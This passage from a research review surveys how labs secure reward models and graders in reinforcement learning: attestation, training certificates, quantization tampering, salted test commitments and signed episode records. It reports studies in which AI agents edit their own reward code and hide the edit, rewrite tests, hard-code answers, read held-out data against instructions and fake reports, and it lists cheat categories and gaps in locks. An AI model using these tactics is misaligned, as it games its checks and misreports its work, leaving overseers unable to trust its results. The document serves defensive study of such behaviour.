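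In Atlas, the untrusted parties are the companies that rent out computing power, the sites that host models, and the producers of models and data. A client program hashes every input to a training job and has a verification service check each hash against a known good value. The job then runs in the protected environment. Afterward, the client signs a record of the job with a key generated by the hardware and sends it to a transparency log. The record contains hashes of the inputs' attestations, so a verifier can follow the chain back to the original data.

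In one of the two case studies, Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned a *reranker*, which is similar to a reward model and scores how well a passage answers a query. Each query in its training data came with a good and a bad passage, much like the lab's pairs of patches. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The evidence for Atlas's security is a written analysis that matches each threat to a mechanism.

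### Weaknesses of trusted hardware

Trusted hardware requires trust in the chip and its manufacturer instead of the operator. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and they exclude physical attacks and *side-channel attacks*. In a side-channel attack, a program outside the protected environment infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to require trusted hardware partly because researchers have repeatedly found side channels in Intel's SGX and TDX designs. Atlas uses TDX. If such an attack exposed a signing key, the attacker could sign records for jobs that never ran in a protected environment.

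Another limitation is coverage of GPUs, where most training and scoring happens. Spoczynski and colleagues describe support for attesting GPUs as a remaining challenge. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential computing mode, which Gan and Ghodsi see as a complement to Sentry.

Even flawless hardware can prove only that an approved program ran on particular inputs. Somebody still has to decide whether the program deserved approval. For example, a reward model trained on careless comparisons can still have a valid attestation if the training ran in a protected environment.

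### Certifying a run without trusting whoever ran it

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, start from an untrusted person or company that trains a model and might lie about the data. This attacker controls the training code, the data, the memory and the storage. A small program runs beside the training process and produces a certificate in five steps:

1. Before each update, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and a hash of the data batch.
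2. After the update, it records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. It derives a random number from these records, which selects about 1% of updates for checking.
4. For a selected update, it repeats the computation with the declared code and compares the results.
5. It signs the records and links them to the previous ones, using each signing key only once.

The attacker has to commit to an update before learning whether the program will check it. Repeating one update on the same machine with the same compiled code is also much easier than repeating a whole training run, which is presumably why the method can work despite rounding differences.

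The program fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix and hashing the product. In exact arithmetic, any change that leaves the product the same must alter many weights, which makes the change easier to find by sampling. Liu and Sharma tried to evade the fingerprint by optimizing a 100-million-parameter model's weights directly against it, but the fingerprint still detected every altered model they report.

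If a check always exposes a false update, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ false updates is

$$1-0.99^k$$

This gives a 95% chance of detection when 300 updates are false, but only 1% when a single update is. The method is therefore suited to detecting attacks that need many updates. The formal guarantee is weaker still against changes that evade the fingerprint, because the check then compares just one randomly chosen weight. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training with the method took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

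Liu and Sharma's weakest assumption seems to be that the attacker can't extract, forge or modify the fast version of the small program, which protects its keys by obfuscating its code. But the attacker has the program on its own machine and can study it indefinitely. The security proof assumes a stronger method, in which the program produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly.

The lab could use this method to show that its reward model learned only from the declared comparisons. The method would be less useful for checking the training of the date task's coding agent, because in reinforcement learning the batch includes the rewards. If the impostor `uvx` produces a reward of 1, the certificate records that reward as part of the batch. Repeating the update then gives the same weights, and the check passes.

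### Signed weights and quantized weights

The lab may now have a signed reward model with a certified training run, but its grading servers might load a different file. To score patches quickly, labs often *quantize* a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This creates a new file with a new digest, and the signature on the original weights doesn't cover it.

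Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders could verify this step. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized GGUF models on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, and excluded two that had no suitable file. For the remaining 198, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed the original weights, the version of the quantizing software, the calibration data (used to identify which weights matter most) and the build environment (including the compiler, its settings and the type of processor).

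None of the 198 repositories recorded the build environment, partly because the format has no field for it. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four unusually well-documented repositories. They reproduced one with only the published information and seven after adding two details. One was the exact number format of each part of the model, which the label "Q4_K_M" does not fully determine. The other was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. On a different type of processor, they reproduced only five.

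In a separate test, turning off the combined operation made the output identical on both types of computer for all four quantized formats. The loss in quality was too small to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, the developers of llama.cpp, the main software for this format, had not turned the operation off by default.

The calibration data was harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, although they typically differed by only about 0.005%. Quantizing with the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 parts, so a verifier needs the original calibration file and its digest.

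These differences could hide tampering. In a model with about 1.1 billion 4-bit weights, an attacker could make roughly 2 million small, randomly placed edits before they stood out from the differences between honest builds. A targeted attack can use far fewer edits. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the weights for a single word, which made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the change. The same kind of attack worked on a second prompt and failed on a third.

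Checking a random sample of the file would not reliably find such edits. If an attacker alters 100 of the 27 million blocks in a 7-billion-parameter model, a verifier has to recompute about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block.

In the proposed remedy, whoever quantizes the model signs a manifest covering the original weights, the exact recipe, the calibration data, the build environment and other components such as the tokenizer. Independent rebuilders then repeat the quantization and publish their results in a transparency log. When honest builds always produce identical output, even a one-bit difference is evidence of tampering.

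Liu and Tsai did not study reward models, but the risk probably applies to them too. Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in their last layer, which resembles how a language model scores a possible next word. Suppose someone edits the quantized readability model so that patches containing a certain comment score 0.02 higher. If eight patches would otherwise tie and only one contains the comment, that patch gets an advantage of +2.65. Raising every score by 0.02 would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

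The lab is better placed than an outside verifier to reproduce a quantized model because it has the original weights and controls the build. It can record the compiler settings, keep the calibration file, repeat the quantization on a second machine, and let the grading servers load the result only if both machines produce identical files. This may not work for methods that quantize on GPUs, which Liu and Tsai did not test.

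An exact match also does not protect against weights that were malicious from the start. Earlier researchers built models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once quantized, even if nobody tampers with the quantization. The lab should therefore measure how well the quantized model agrees with human raters, rather than rely on a result for the original.

### Tests with a trainee as the attacker

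None of these evaluations included an adversarial trainee, meaning a model that could earn a reward by defeating the checks and then learn from its success. The table lists the attacks each evaluation included and one way that, in our judgment, a trainee might still influence the score.

| System or study | Attacks in the evaluation | What a trainee might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry | None; the tests measure speed and memory | Write comments that an unaltered reward model overrates |
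| AIBoMGen | Changes to recorded files | Escape from the training container, if the platform ever runs its code |
| Atlas | None; a written analysis covers the threats | Tamper from inside, if its sandbox shares the reward model's protected environment |
| Training Witnesses | False data, altered weights and an attempt to evade the fingerprint | Get a forged score into a batch |
| Quantization study | Simulated edits to quantized weights | Edit the file, if the lab uses the trainee as a coding agent on its quantization scripts |

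OpenSSF Model Signing and CoSAI's guide are a standard and a set of recommendations, so they have no comparable experiment.

The missing experiments matter less for the weights than they would for `test.py`, because the reward model normally runs on a separate server, where the trainee can send it text but can't write to its files. The easiest attack is therefore reward hacking, the first in the table, which leaves every digest unchanged. A trainee that adds "This code is clear and idiomatic" above its function may get a higher readability score from an authentic reward model.

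### Dependencies that provenance records miss

Every file in a grading pipeline can be authentic even when the combination is wrong. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* calls the cause *behavioral coupling*: one component works properly only with a particular version of another, but no package manager tracks that requirement.

Reward models have several such couplings. A lab may train a small *adapter*, a set of extra weights that modifies a larger base model, because this takes less compute than retraining the whole model. The adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. If an engineer updates the base model, both files may still have valid signatures even though the scores they produce together are meaningless. A reward model also depends on the template that combines the patch and the instructions into a single prompt. Liu and Tsai cite research in which attackers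 hid a backdoor in a model's chat template without changing the weights.

With a language model judge, the prompt and the program that reads the judge's answer must also match. Suppose the judge used to write "Score: 7" and a new version writes "7/10". A carelessly written program might read the second answer as 10 or record a 0, and training would continue without an error message.

A lab that rents its judge from another company may not even know when the model has changed. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on one test of identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that users had no public list of changes and no way to go back to the earlier version. A pin requires a fixed file, but a rented model's name is closer to a tag. A lab that needs stable scores over a long training run should probably run the judge from weights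 it holds.

The suggested solution resembles a *lockfile*, which records the exact version of every package in a software project. A lockfile for the readability score would list the base model, adapter, tokenizer, template, quantized file, inference engine and GPU driver as one approved combination, and the server would refuse to score anything with a different one. Writing a complete list is difficult. A sample of 48 open-source projects that together make up a typical AI system depended on 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total.

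### Evaluation data and hidden tests

Evaluation data is easier to verify than weights because it rarely changes during a run and people can read it. A signed manifest for the date task would list the digests of `test.py`, the input dates, the expected answers and any judge prompt. The checker should also reject any file the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise someone could add a `conftest.py` beside the tests, and `pytest` would run it automatically while every listed digest still matched.

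Sometimes the lab also has to convince outsiders. Suppose it reports that the trained model passed 90% of a set of hidden tests, and an auditor wants evidence that the lab did not replace the hard ones after seeing the results. If the lab published the tests in advance, they would no longer be hidden, so it can instead publish a *commitment*, which in its simplest form is the digest of the tests. After training, the lab reveals the tests, and the auditor checks that they match the digest.

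A plain digest does not hide an answer that somebody can guess. Suppose the lab publishes a digest of each expected answer, and one answer is a date in 2027. A trainee that obtains the digest can hash all 365 possible dates in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. A digest of the whole test file is safer if the file contains a lot that the trainee can't predict, but not much safer if the lab generated the file from a familiar template and only one date is unknown.

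The solution is to add a *salt*, a long random string, before hashing. For an answer $m$ and a salt $r$ of 32 random bytes, the lab publishes

$$C = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The trainee would now have to guess the salt as well as the date to test a guess, and there are $2^{256}$ possible salts. The lab later reveals both $r$ and $m$, and the auditor recomputes $C$. The lab still can't change the answer, because it would need to find a different salt and answer that produce the same digest.

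The salt has to stay secret until the lab reveals the answer, unlike the salts that websites store beside hashed passwords. Each answer also needs its own salt. If the lab used one salt for 100 answers and revealed it with the first, anyone could use it to guess the other 99.

Liu and Sharma deliberately include fingerprints of short stretches of the training data in their certificates, so that a verifier who has a particular text can check whether the model trained on it. This helps detect whether a benchmark leaked into the training data. But if a hidden test were fingerprinted the same way, a trainee could use the fingerprints to confirm its guesses about the test.

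Even with commitments, the lab could cheat by committing to ten sets of tests and revealing only the one on which its model did best. If the lab published all its commitments in a transparency log before training, the auditor could count them and ask for the other sets. The auditor would still have no proof that the model never had access to the tests, because the grading server needs the answers throughout the run and a commitment doesn't protect the copy stored there.

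## Experiments in which agents can edit the grader or find it locked

Unlike the prototypes for weights and evaluation data, experiments with coding agents include an adversary. Researchers put a grader where a model can reach it, sometimes behind a lock, and count how often the model alters or bypasses it.

### From flattery to reward code

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. They trained a language model in a series of environments, each of which rewarded a more serious kind of cheating. In the first, the model earned reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. They then tested the model in an environment where it had a version of its own code and could edit the function that computed its reward. They never trained it in that environment, so any tampering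 there had to carry over from the earlier ones.

The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. The one-in-730 rate is low for a finished model but high for one still in training. At that rate, a run with 64 tasks per step and eight attempts at each would produce about two such episodes every three steps, and GRPO would reinforce them.

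Training the model to be harmless didn't significantly change the rate of tampering. Training it not to flatter reduced the rate substantially, though not to zero. Denison's team had told the model it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for planning, so the rate is weak evidence about models without those aids.

Later experiments kept training models while they could edit the grader. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, two small models tried to rewrite the test function from the first steps, but most attempts failed because the new tests contained checks that the models' own solutions couldn't pass. After about ten steps, the models switched to solving the problems honestly. They solved few of the medium and hard problems, and after about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements, which always pass. On easier problems, one of the two models kept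 solving honestly. The models seem to have returned to tampering because honest solving rarely earned reward, which fits the earlier calculation for a single forgery among seven failures.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. Two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheats, and repeated the reinforcement learning. One model that had not learned to cheat before now cheated on 96% of problems.

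That model replaced the check in the test file, which a digest of the file would expose. Another model changed the target number in the puzzle file to match a sum it could do. A digest wouldn't distinguish this from honest work, because the model is supposed to write its answer in the same file. The checker has to compare the file line by line and allow changes only to the answer.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines agents that rewrite their own *harness*, the program that runs, scores and records their attempts. It gives the example of a two-line edit that overwrites the recorded accuracy with 1.0. In the study, a language model audited published runs of five systems and reported tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system. The paper's definition of tampering includes missing records and wrong attributions, and the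 auditor misjudged about one in ten planted examples, so these figures are better evidence that tampering occurs than of how often it inflates a score.

### Two routes and four locking regimes

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) comes closest to testing whether protecting the grader's files is enough. An agent must improve a machine learning model that predicts credit risk, classifies images or labels the sentiment of sentences. Each episode starts in a fresh workspace containing a training script, an evaluation script, a reference version of the metric, and the data, including the test set. The agent can propose edits to any of these files, and a runner applies them, trains the model and evaluates it.

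The agent can inflate its score in two ways. It can edit the evaluation script to report a better number, or have the training script read the held-out test data so that the model learns the answers. The second method breaches the test data's confidentiality but leaves the grader's integrity intact. To tell the two apart, the runner hashes the evaluation script, logs which files the training script reads, and compares the reported score with the reference.

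Atinafu and Cohen tried four regimes. The evaluator lock records any change to the evaluator script's hash and computes the score with an untouched copy from outside the workspace. The read block stops the training script from opening test files. The full lock combines the two.

| Regime | Altering the evaluator | Reading held-out data | Scripted attacks that succeeded by either route | Unscripted episodes with a compromised score |
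|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | Open | Open | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator lock | Closed | Open | 100% | 0% |
| Read block | Open | Closed | 100% | 50% |
| Full lock | Closed | Closed | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacker tried both routes in 120 episodes per regime with each of two language models. Every attempt succeeded if the route was open and failed if it was closed. The evaluator lock stopped every edit to the evaluator but none of the leaks, so file integrity alone wasn't enough. The runner protected the score by ignoring the workspace's copy of the evaluator, and the recorded hash played no part in this. A lab can get similar protection by grading the date task in a fresh container.

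The unscripted agents were told to improve the metric, and their instructions did not suggest cheating. They tried to alter the evaluator in half of their episodes and never tried to read the held-out data. That figure pools two agents that each ran half of the episodes, so one may have tried this nearly every time and the other hardly ever. Any patch to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Models this weak may have reached the evaluator by accident while editing whatever they could find, but training would still reward an accidental edit that raised the score.

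Telling agents not to read held-out data does not reliably keep them from using it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read the held-out tests in 14 of 88 runs at the loosest of four instruction levels, and in none of 88 at the strictest, which told it not to read the folder. GLM-5.2, given the same strict instruction, ran the hidden solution script and reasoned that the rule forbade only reading it.

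How much locking slowed a run depended on what the agent did. With a control agent that changed nothing, the full lock added about 2% to the median running time. With the unscripted agents, the two regimes that lock the evaluator added 25% to 31%, while the read block alone added only a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to extra checks, repeated evaluations and trusted scoring. The figure would likely be different for the date task. Grading each patch a second time, if that were the only extra work, would add about 36 seconds to a 920-second episode, or 4%.

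The read block works inside the training process, and its logging can miss reads by other programs that the process starts. A training script that launched a separate program to copy the test labels might get past it. The scripted attacks didn't test this, so the full lock's perfect result applies to a weaker attacker than an agent that can choose its own commands.

### What a digest check would have caught

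*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agent could view and edit the test program and most of the test cases. The researchers withheld up to ten cases per problem, checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and asked language models to judge the final code. A person then reviewed the runs these methods flagged.

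For three commercial coding agents, based on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the published percentages work out to 13 runs with hard-coded answers and one with a modified test file. The Gemini agent deleted the test program in another five runs, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself. Checking digests of the test files would have flagged the six runs with modified or deleted files, all of which had correct solutions, and missed all 13 with hard-coded answers.

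The withheld tests did better, flagging fourteen runs that had passed every visible test. On review, seven were reward hacks, three were partial solutions that worked only on some kinds of input, and four were honest mistakes. But another three partial solutions, written by Claude, passed the withheld tests as well.

The best judges made few errors. On 308 submissions from the GPT-5 and Claude agents, GPT-5 as judge missed two of 12 known hacks and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Most of these errors were within a group of nine problems whose tests were faulty or too strict. The true miss rate could be higher, because people didn't systematically review runs that no method had flagged. Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder in large codebases than in contest problems.

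*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, on longer tasks, such as cleaning data and training a model on it, or tracing a fault through server logs. Two Claude 4.5 models never cheated on the standard tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest cheating rate, 13.9%. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base architecture and pretraining but had much less reinforcement learning. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning increases cheating.

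The benchmark sorts exploits into six categories. The last column is a judgment about a check on the digests of the grader's files.

| Category | Example | Would the digest check notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Edit the verification script, or replace one of its functions in memory | Yes for the edited file, no for the change in memory |
| Sequence manipulation | Invent a model's test results without training the model | No |
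| Leakage | Copy the answers from a file the grader left nearby | No |
| Proxy gaming | Write output with little content that satisfies a careless parser | No |
| Special-casing | Hard-code the answers to the visible checks | No |
| Denial of evaluation | Crash the grader or exhaust its memory | No, unless the crash alters a file |

In two tasks, agents took shortcuts without changing the grader. The first task was to extract certain request identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found an index containing the answers, and copied them, using only two calls. In the second task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, saw that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

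Sequence manipulation made up 31% of exploits and leakage 24%. A figure caption lists tampering at 19% but also as the second most common category, which conflicts with the 24% for leakage. If 19% is right, a digest check would have caught at most about a fifth of the exploits, and fewer if some of the tampering happened in memory.

A different use of hashes can catch some of the rest. When one step of a task depends on another, Thaman's grader recomputes the earlier step and compares hashes of the results, so an invented intermediate file fails even if it has the right format. This works because the grader can compute the correct result itself and doesn't need a digest published in advance.

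### Harder tasks and stronger boundaries

Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the loopholes unchanged. The hard versions have more data, tighter time limits and more hidden checks, and the median honest solution takes 23 tool calls instead of 12. Cheating rose for all 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself, but a rise in all 13 models is hard to attribute to chance.

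A lab can get a reassuring result by testing a grader lock on easy tasks, then train on hard ones, where agents succeed honestly less often and have more reason to cheat. Tests of the lock should therefore include tasks that the agent usually fails.

The benchmark also measured how much each kind of protection helped. Averaged over all models, the cheating rate was 6.5% without protection.

| Protection | Cheating rate |
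|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes that must carry through the intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Removal of unnecessary files | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, protected files and strict parsing | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The protection closest to file integrity worked best of the four, but it left more than half of the cheating in place. If the measures had worked independently, all four together would have left about 1.3%, so they overlapped very little. The success rate was 82.8% with all four and 83.2% without them, a difference well within chance.

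### A faulty grader with a valid signature

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studies what a model learns from an unaltered grader that scores the wrong thing. This requires a task where a program can also compute the right score, so the paper uses access-control policies. A policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any previous violations. The model must explain each decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute exactly which features matter.

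The exact grader combines precision $P$, the share of named features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of a minimal sufficient set of features that the explanation names:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It also deducts points for excessive length or a wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several faulty graders. They also scored every attempt with the exact grader, but did not use those scores in training.

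One faulty grader checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, so it doesn't penalize irrelevant ones. Late in training, the model named eight features in a case where three mattered, and the faulty grader gave it full marks. If those three form the only minimal set, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, which gives an exact score of about 0.55.

The model scored 0.731 on the exact measure before this training. Where the table gives two results, they come from different random seeds.

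| Grader used for training | What it gets wrong | Exact score afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Out of date | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model judge | Reads the explanation less precisely | 0.865 |

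In the first sufficiency run, the faulty grader gave a score of 0.940 when the exact score was 0.667. A lab that watched only the reward would have seen excellent progress, and every digest and signature on the grader would have been valid. The outcome-only grader failed differently, because almost every explanation contained the right decision word. The attempts in a group therefore scored the same, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

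The out-of-date grader did no measurable harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and group-relative training depends mostly on ranking. A rollback attack, which restores an old grader, therefore does the most damage when the old version can't rank good work above bad. For example, the date task's old image scores a patch that breaks February as highly as a correct fix.

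Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations, counting each tie as half an error. The rate was 21% for the sufficiency grader and 50%, the same as chance, for the outcome-only grader. This rate, whether the grader tended to score too high or too low, and a short pilot run together predicted which kind of failure would follow. A lab could run a similar test on pairs of good and bad patches before it signs a grader.

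The direction of the result is better established than its size. When the researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment in different software, the exact score was lower than the control's in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The drop was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and they couldn't explain why it was smaller. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

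### The objection that file permissions would fix this

Many of these experiments give a model write access to its own grader. *From Rebound to Remedy* acknowledges that a lab can remove this access. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, locking the evaluator reduced successful tampering from 50% to zero. Some developers already separate grading from the agent's environment. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) keeps the agent and the grader in separate containers, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes evaluating each patch in a separate environment during training.

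Letting agents edit the tests is useful for research because rewriting them is easy to distinguish from honest solving. *From Rebound to Remedy* can therefore follow how the habit develops without disputes over individual cases. This justifies the method, but it gives no reason to expect agents to rewrite tests at the same rate in a well-configured lab.

The set-up is also less artificial than it looks. Khalifa and colleagues point to reports of models manipulating tests in developers' own training systems. Thaman says that the unprotected version of the benchmark copies common practice and contains no planted weaknesses. He cites the example of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark that puts test files in a workspace the agent can read. Agents have also exploited accidental misconfigurations. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents without a sandbox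 found cached results from previous evaluations, read the expected answer and repeated it word for word.

The last example also shows a limit of the objection, because the agents only read files and restricting write access wouldn't have stopped them. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes restoring protected test files before scoring, but its developers also had to remove Git history and leftover copies of the code because models were retrieving fixes from them. The Beam developers removed similar material but still used a model to check passing patches for reward hacking.

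The objection is right about evaluator edits. A lab that grades on a separate machine shouldn't expect successful edits in half of its episodes, and labs should set up that separation before building anything more elaborate. But correct permissions don't make the reward trustworthy, because they don't prevent hard-coding or fix faulty graders.

### Training against the lock

Atinafu and Cohen, Gabor and colleagues, and Thaman ran the experiments that compare locks and detectors most clearly, but all of them tested finished models. They did not update the weights after each episode, so a model that found a gap in the lock by chance was no more likely to use it next time. Zero successes in 120 scripted episodes is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, even for the fixed attack used in those episodes. Over a million training episodes, a far lower rate would be enough for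 training to start reinforcing the exploit.

Khalifa and colleagues trained a model against a form of tamper detection. They deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever a model passed the test without solving the puzzle. In their environment, a model can only do this by improperly changing a file, so comparing files could supply the same signal. Cheating fell below 20%, and honest performance kept improving.

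The deduction helps only in groups where some attempts succeed honestly, which was presumably common enough in these puzzles. If the other seven attempts in a group all fail honestly, a forgery that scores 0.25 after the largest deduction gets a group-relative advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. A lab that detects a forgery should therefore score it no higher than an honest failure.

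Punishing detectable tampering also reduced hard-coding, a kind of cheating that leaves every file intact, on a separate set of programming problems. Without a penalty, training on the puzzles raised the rate of hard-coding on those problems from 3% to 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. With the largest penalty, the rate was 15%. But the puzzles offered no way to cheat without changing a file, so the model could not learn from them that undetected cheating would still be rewarded.

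*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated rule systems, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, and patched loopholes as the models found them. The models kept finding new loopholes over 100 rounds. Many patches addressed only a loophole's visible form, so later outputs often used the same underlying trick while appearing to comply. A rule written in words is easier to satisfy superficially than a digest is, so the result may not carry over to graders.

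A direct test would train a coding model on hard tasks with a pinned grader in a separate container. It would penalize every change the checker detects and deliberately leave open one route the checker can't detect. If use of that route grows faster than in an otherwise identical run without the penalty, the model is learning from the penalty to avoid detection.

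## Rewards computed from a signed record of the episode

A grader can be authentic, pinned and running on a separate machine, and still score a false input. Suppose the maintainers of the date library also want the trainee to write a short report saying whether the tests passed on the final code, and forbid it to open a repository file that holds other services' passwords. Even if the judge and the tests are signed, a judge that reads the report has only the trainee's claim about the test run, and tests on the final code can't show whether the trainee opened the password file.

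Ghosh's *Signed RL Environments* (November 2026) proposes computing the reward only from evidence the agent cannot write. A program outside the agent's reach signs each action as it happens, and the grader uses that signed record and the final state of the task's services.

### One recorded episode

Applied to the extended date task, an episode would go like this:

1. The framework starts the agent's container and, in separate containers, a signer, a network proxy and a packet filter. The agent can't act until the filter's rules are in place.
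2. The agent can run a command, write a file or finish. The harness has the signer record each call before it runs, then adds the exit code, the output and the digest of every file in the working folder. It also ends every process the agent started, so nothing keeps running in the background.
3. Network requests go to the proxy, which forwards nothing. The proxy signs a description of each request before answering it, and refuses the request if it can't sign. The packet filter drops all other traffic, except to the task's own services.
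4. A process with administrator rights watches the password file. When the kernel reports that something has opened the file, that event goes into the signed record.
5. At the end, the harness adds the final state of the files and services and exports everything as one bundle.
6. A verifier with no network access checks the bundle against keys pinned in the task. If the bundle is invalid or has a gap, the reward is 0. Otherwise each requirement gets a 0 or a 1, and the reward is 1 only if every requirement gets a 1.

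The fake `uvx` would have no effect here, because the verifier runs the hidden tests itself and the trainee's code is confined to a process that can return only an answer. If the trainee typed "17 passed" into its report without running anything, the verifier would find no matching test run in the record.

Ghosh's graders check for the effects of a forbidden action and ignore the wording of commands. The kernel records the same event whether an agent opens a file by naming it, by building its path from two pieces, or by searching a whole folder.

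### What recomputing a reward establishes

The reward depends only on the bundle and the scoring program, so anyone who has both can recalculate it. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), an earlier study that used the same signer, rechecked all 1,275 signed verdicts from one experiment and reproduced each one.

This shows that the score follows from the record, but not that the record is true. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh says that the bundles don't prove who holds the signing keys, so an outsider has to trust the host. A dishonest lab could sign a record of an episode that never took place. To falsify the record, the agent being trained would have to gain access to the signer or corrupt the information that other components send to it. The file watcher looks most exposed because it runs inside the agent's container. If the agent gained administrator rights there, it could stop the watcher, though entries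 already signed would survive.

A true record can also contain misleading evidence, such as a genuine exit code from a test process that the agent's code influenced. The verifier therefore repeats the visible checks in its own confined environment before accepting a claim that the tests passed.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves more generally that the training record alone cannot show whether some passing patches are wrong, even if it includes every response, every score and all the weights. Suppose the same grader gives identical scores in two cases, but every patch that scores 1 is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training proceeds identically and leaves the same record, so any alarm based on that record goes off equally often in both cases. To find the wrong patches, the lab needs outside information about correctness, such as people's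 judgments of a sample of passing patches.

### The release gate

Ghosh requires every grader to pass a test before anyone uses it. Each task comes with two honest solutions and a collection of scripted cheats. The same harness that records a model's actions runs them all, and the grader passes only if it gives every solution a 1 and every cheat a 0. The two solutions use different methods, so a grader can't pass by recognizing only one way of doing the task. Most of the cheats do the whole task honestly and add one violation, which shows that the violation alone brings the score to 0.

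The release includes three tasks. In one, the agent must implement version sorting and report honestly on a test suite that no correct solution can fully pass. In another, it must replace a leaked access key without interrupting the services that use it. The third is a variant of the key task with a longer instruction. The three tasks include a total of 40 distinct scripted cheats of eight kinds.

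| Kind of cheat | Scripts | What the grader has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unbacked or false report | 8 | The record doesn't support the claim |
| Faked test evidence | 6 | The apparent test result doesn't come from a genuine run |
| Changing what the judge reads | 6 | The agent interfered with tests, data or monitoring |
| Hedged report | 4 | The report claims every outcome, or none |
| Plausible but wrong work | 4 | The result looks finished but breaks a requirement |
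| Crossing the scope limit | 5 | The agent used something the instruction put off limits |
| Moving a secret | 5 | A password or key ended up where it shouldn't be |
| Looking for the answer elsewhere | 2 | The agent searched for a solution and then claimed success |

Other developers test graders in related ways. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes attacking the grader directly before training starts. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, describes altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should or should not change the grader's verdict, then checking the verdicts. It also reports training an agent against an early version of the grader. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the language model judge and earned false passes. Such tests cover only the cheats that somebody has thought of, and a model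 in training may find others.

The gate did not catch everything in Ghosh's tasks at first either. Trial episodes and a hostile review turned up several holes:

- A file in the working folder could imitate the test runner.
- Submitted code could search for the hidden test cases while the verifier was running it.
- A solution could memorize the visible data instead of sorting it.
- A disguised copy of the new key got past the search for secrets and scored 1.

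Some honest work also scored 0. Ghosh fixed each problem and turned it into a new scripted cheat or test. One gap remains in the sorting task. A correct solution that also special-cases one pair of versions and truthfully reports a pass would still score 1.

### Eleven of 24 episodes

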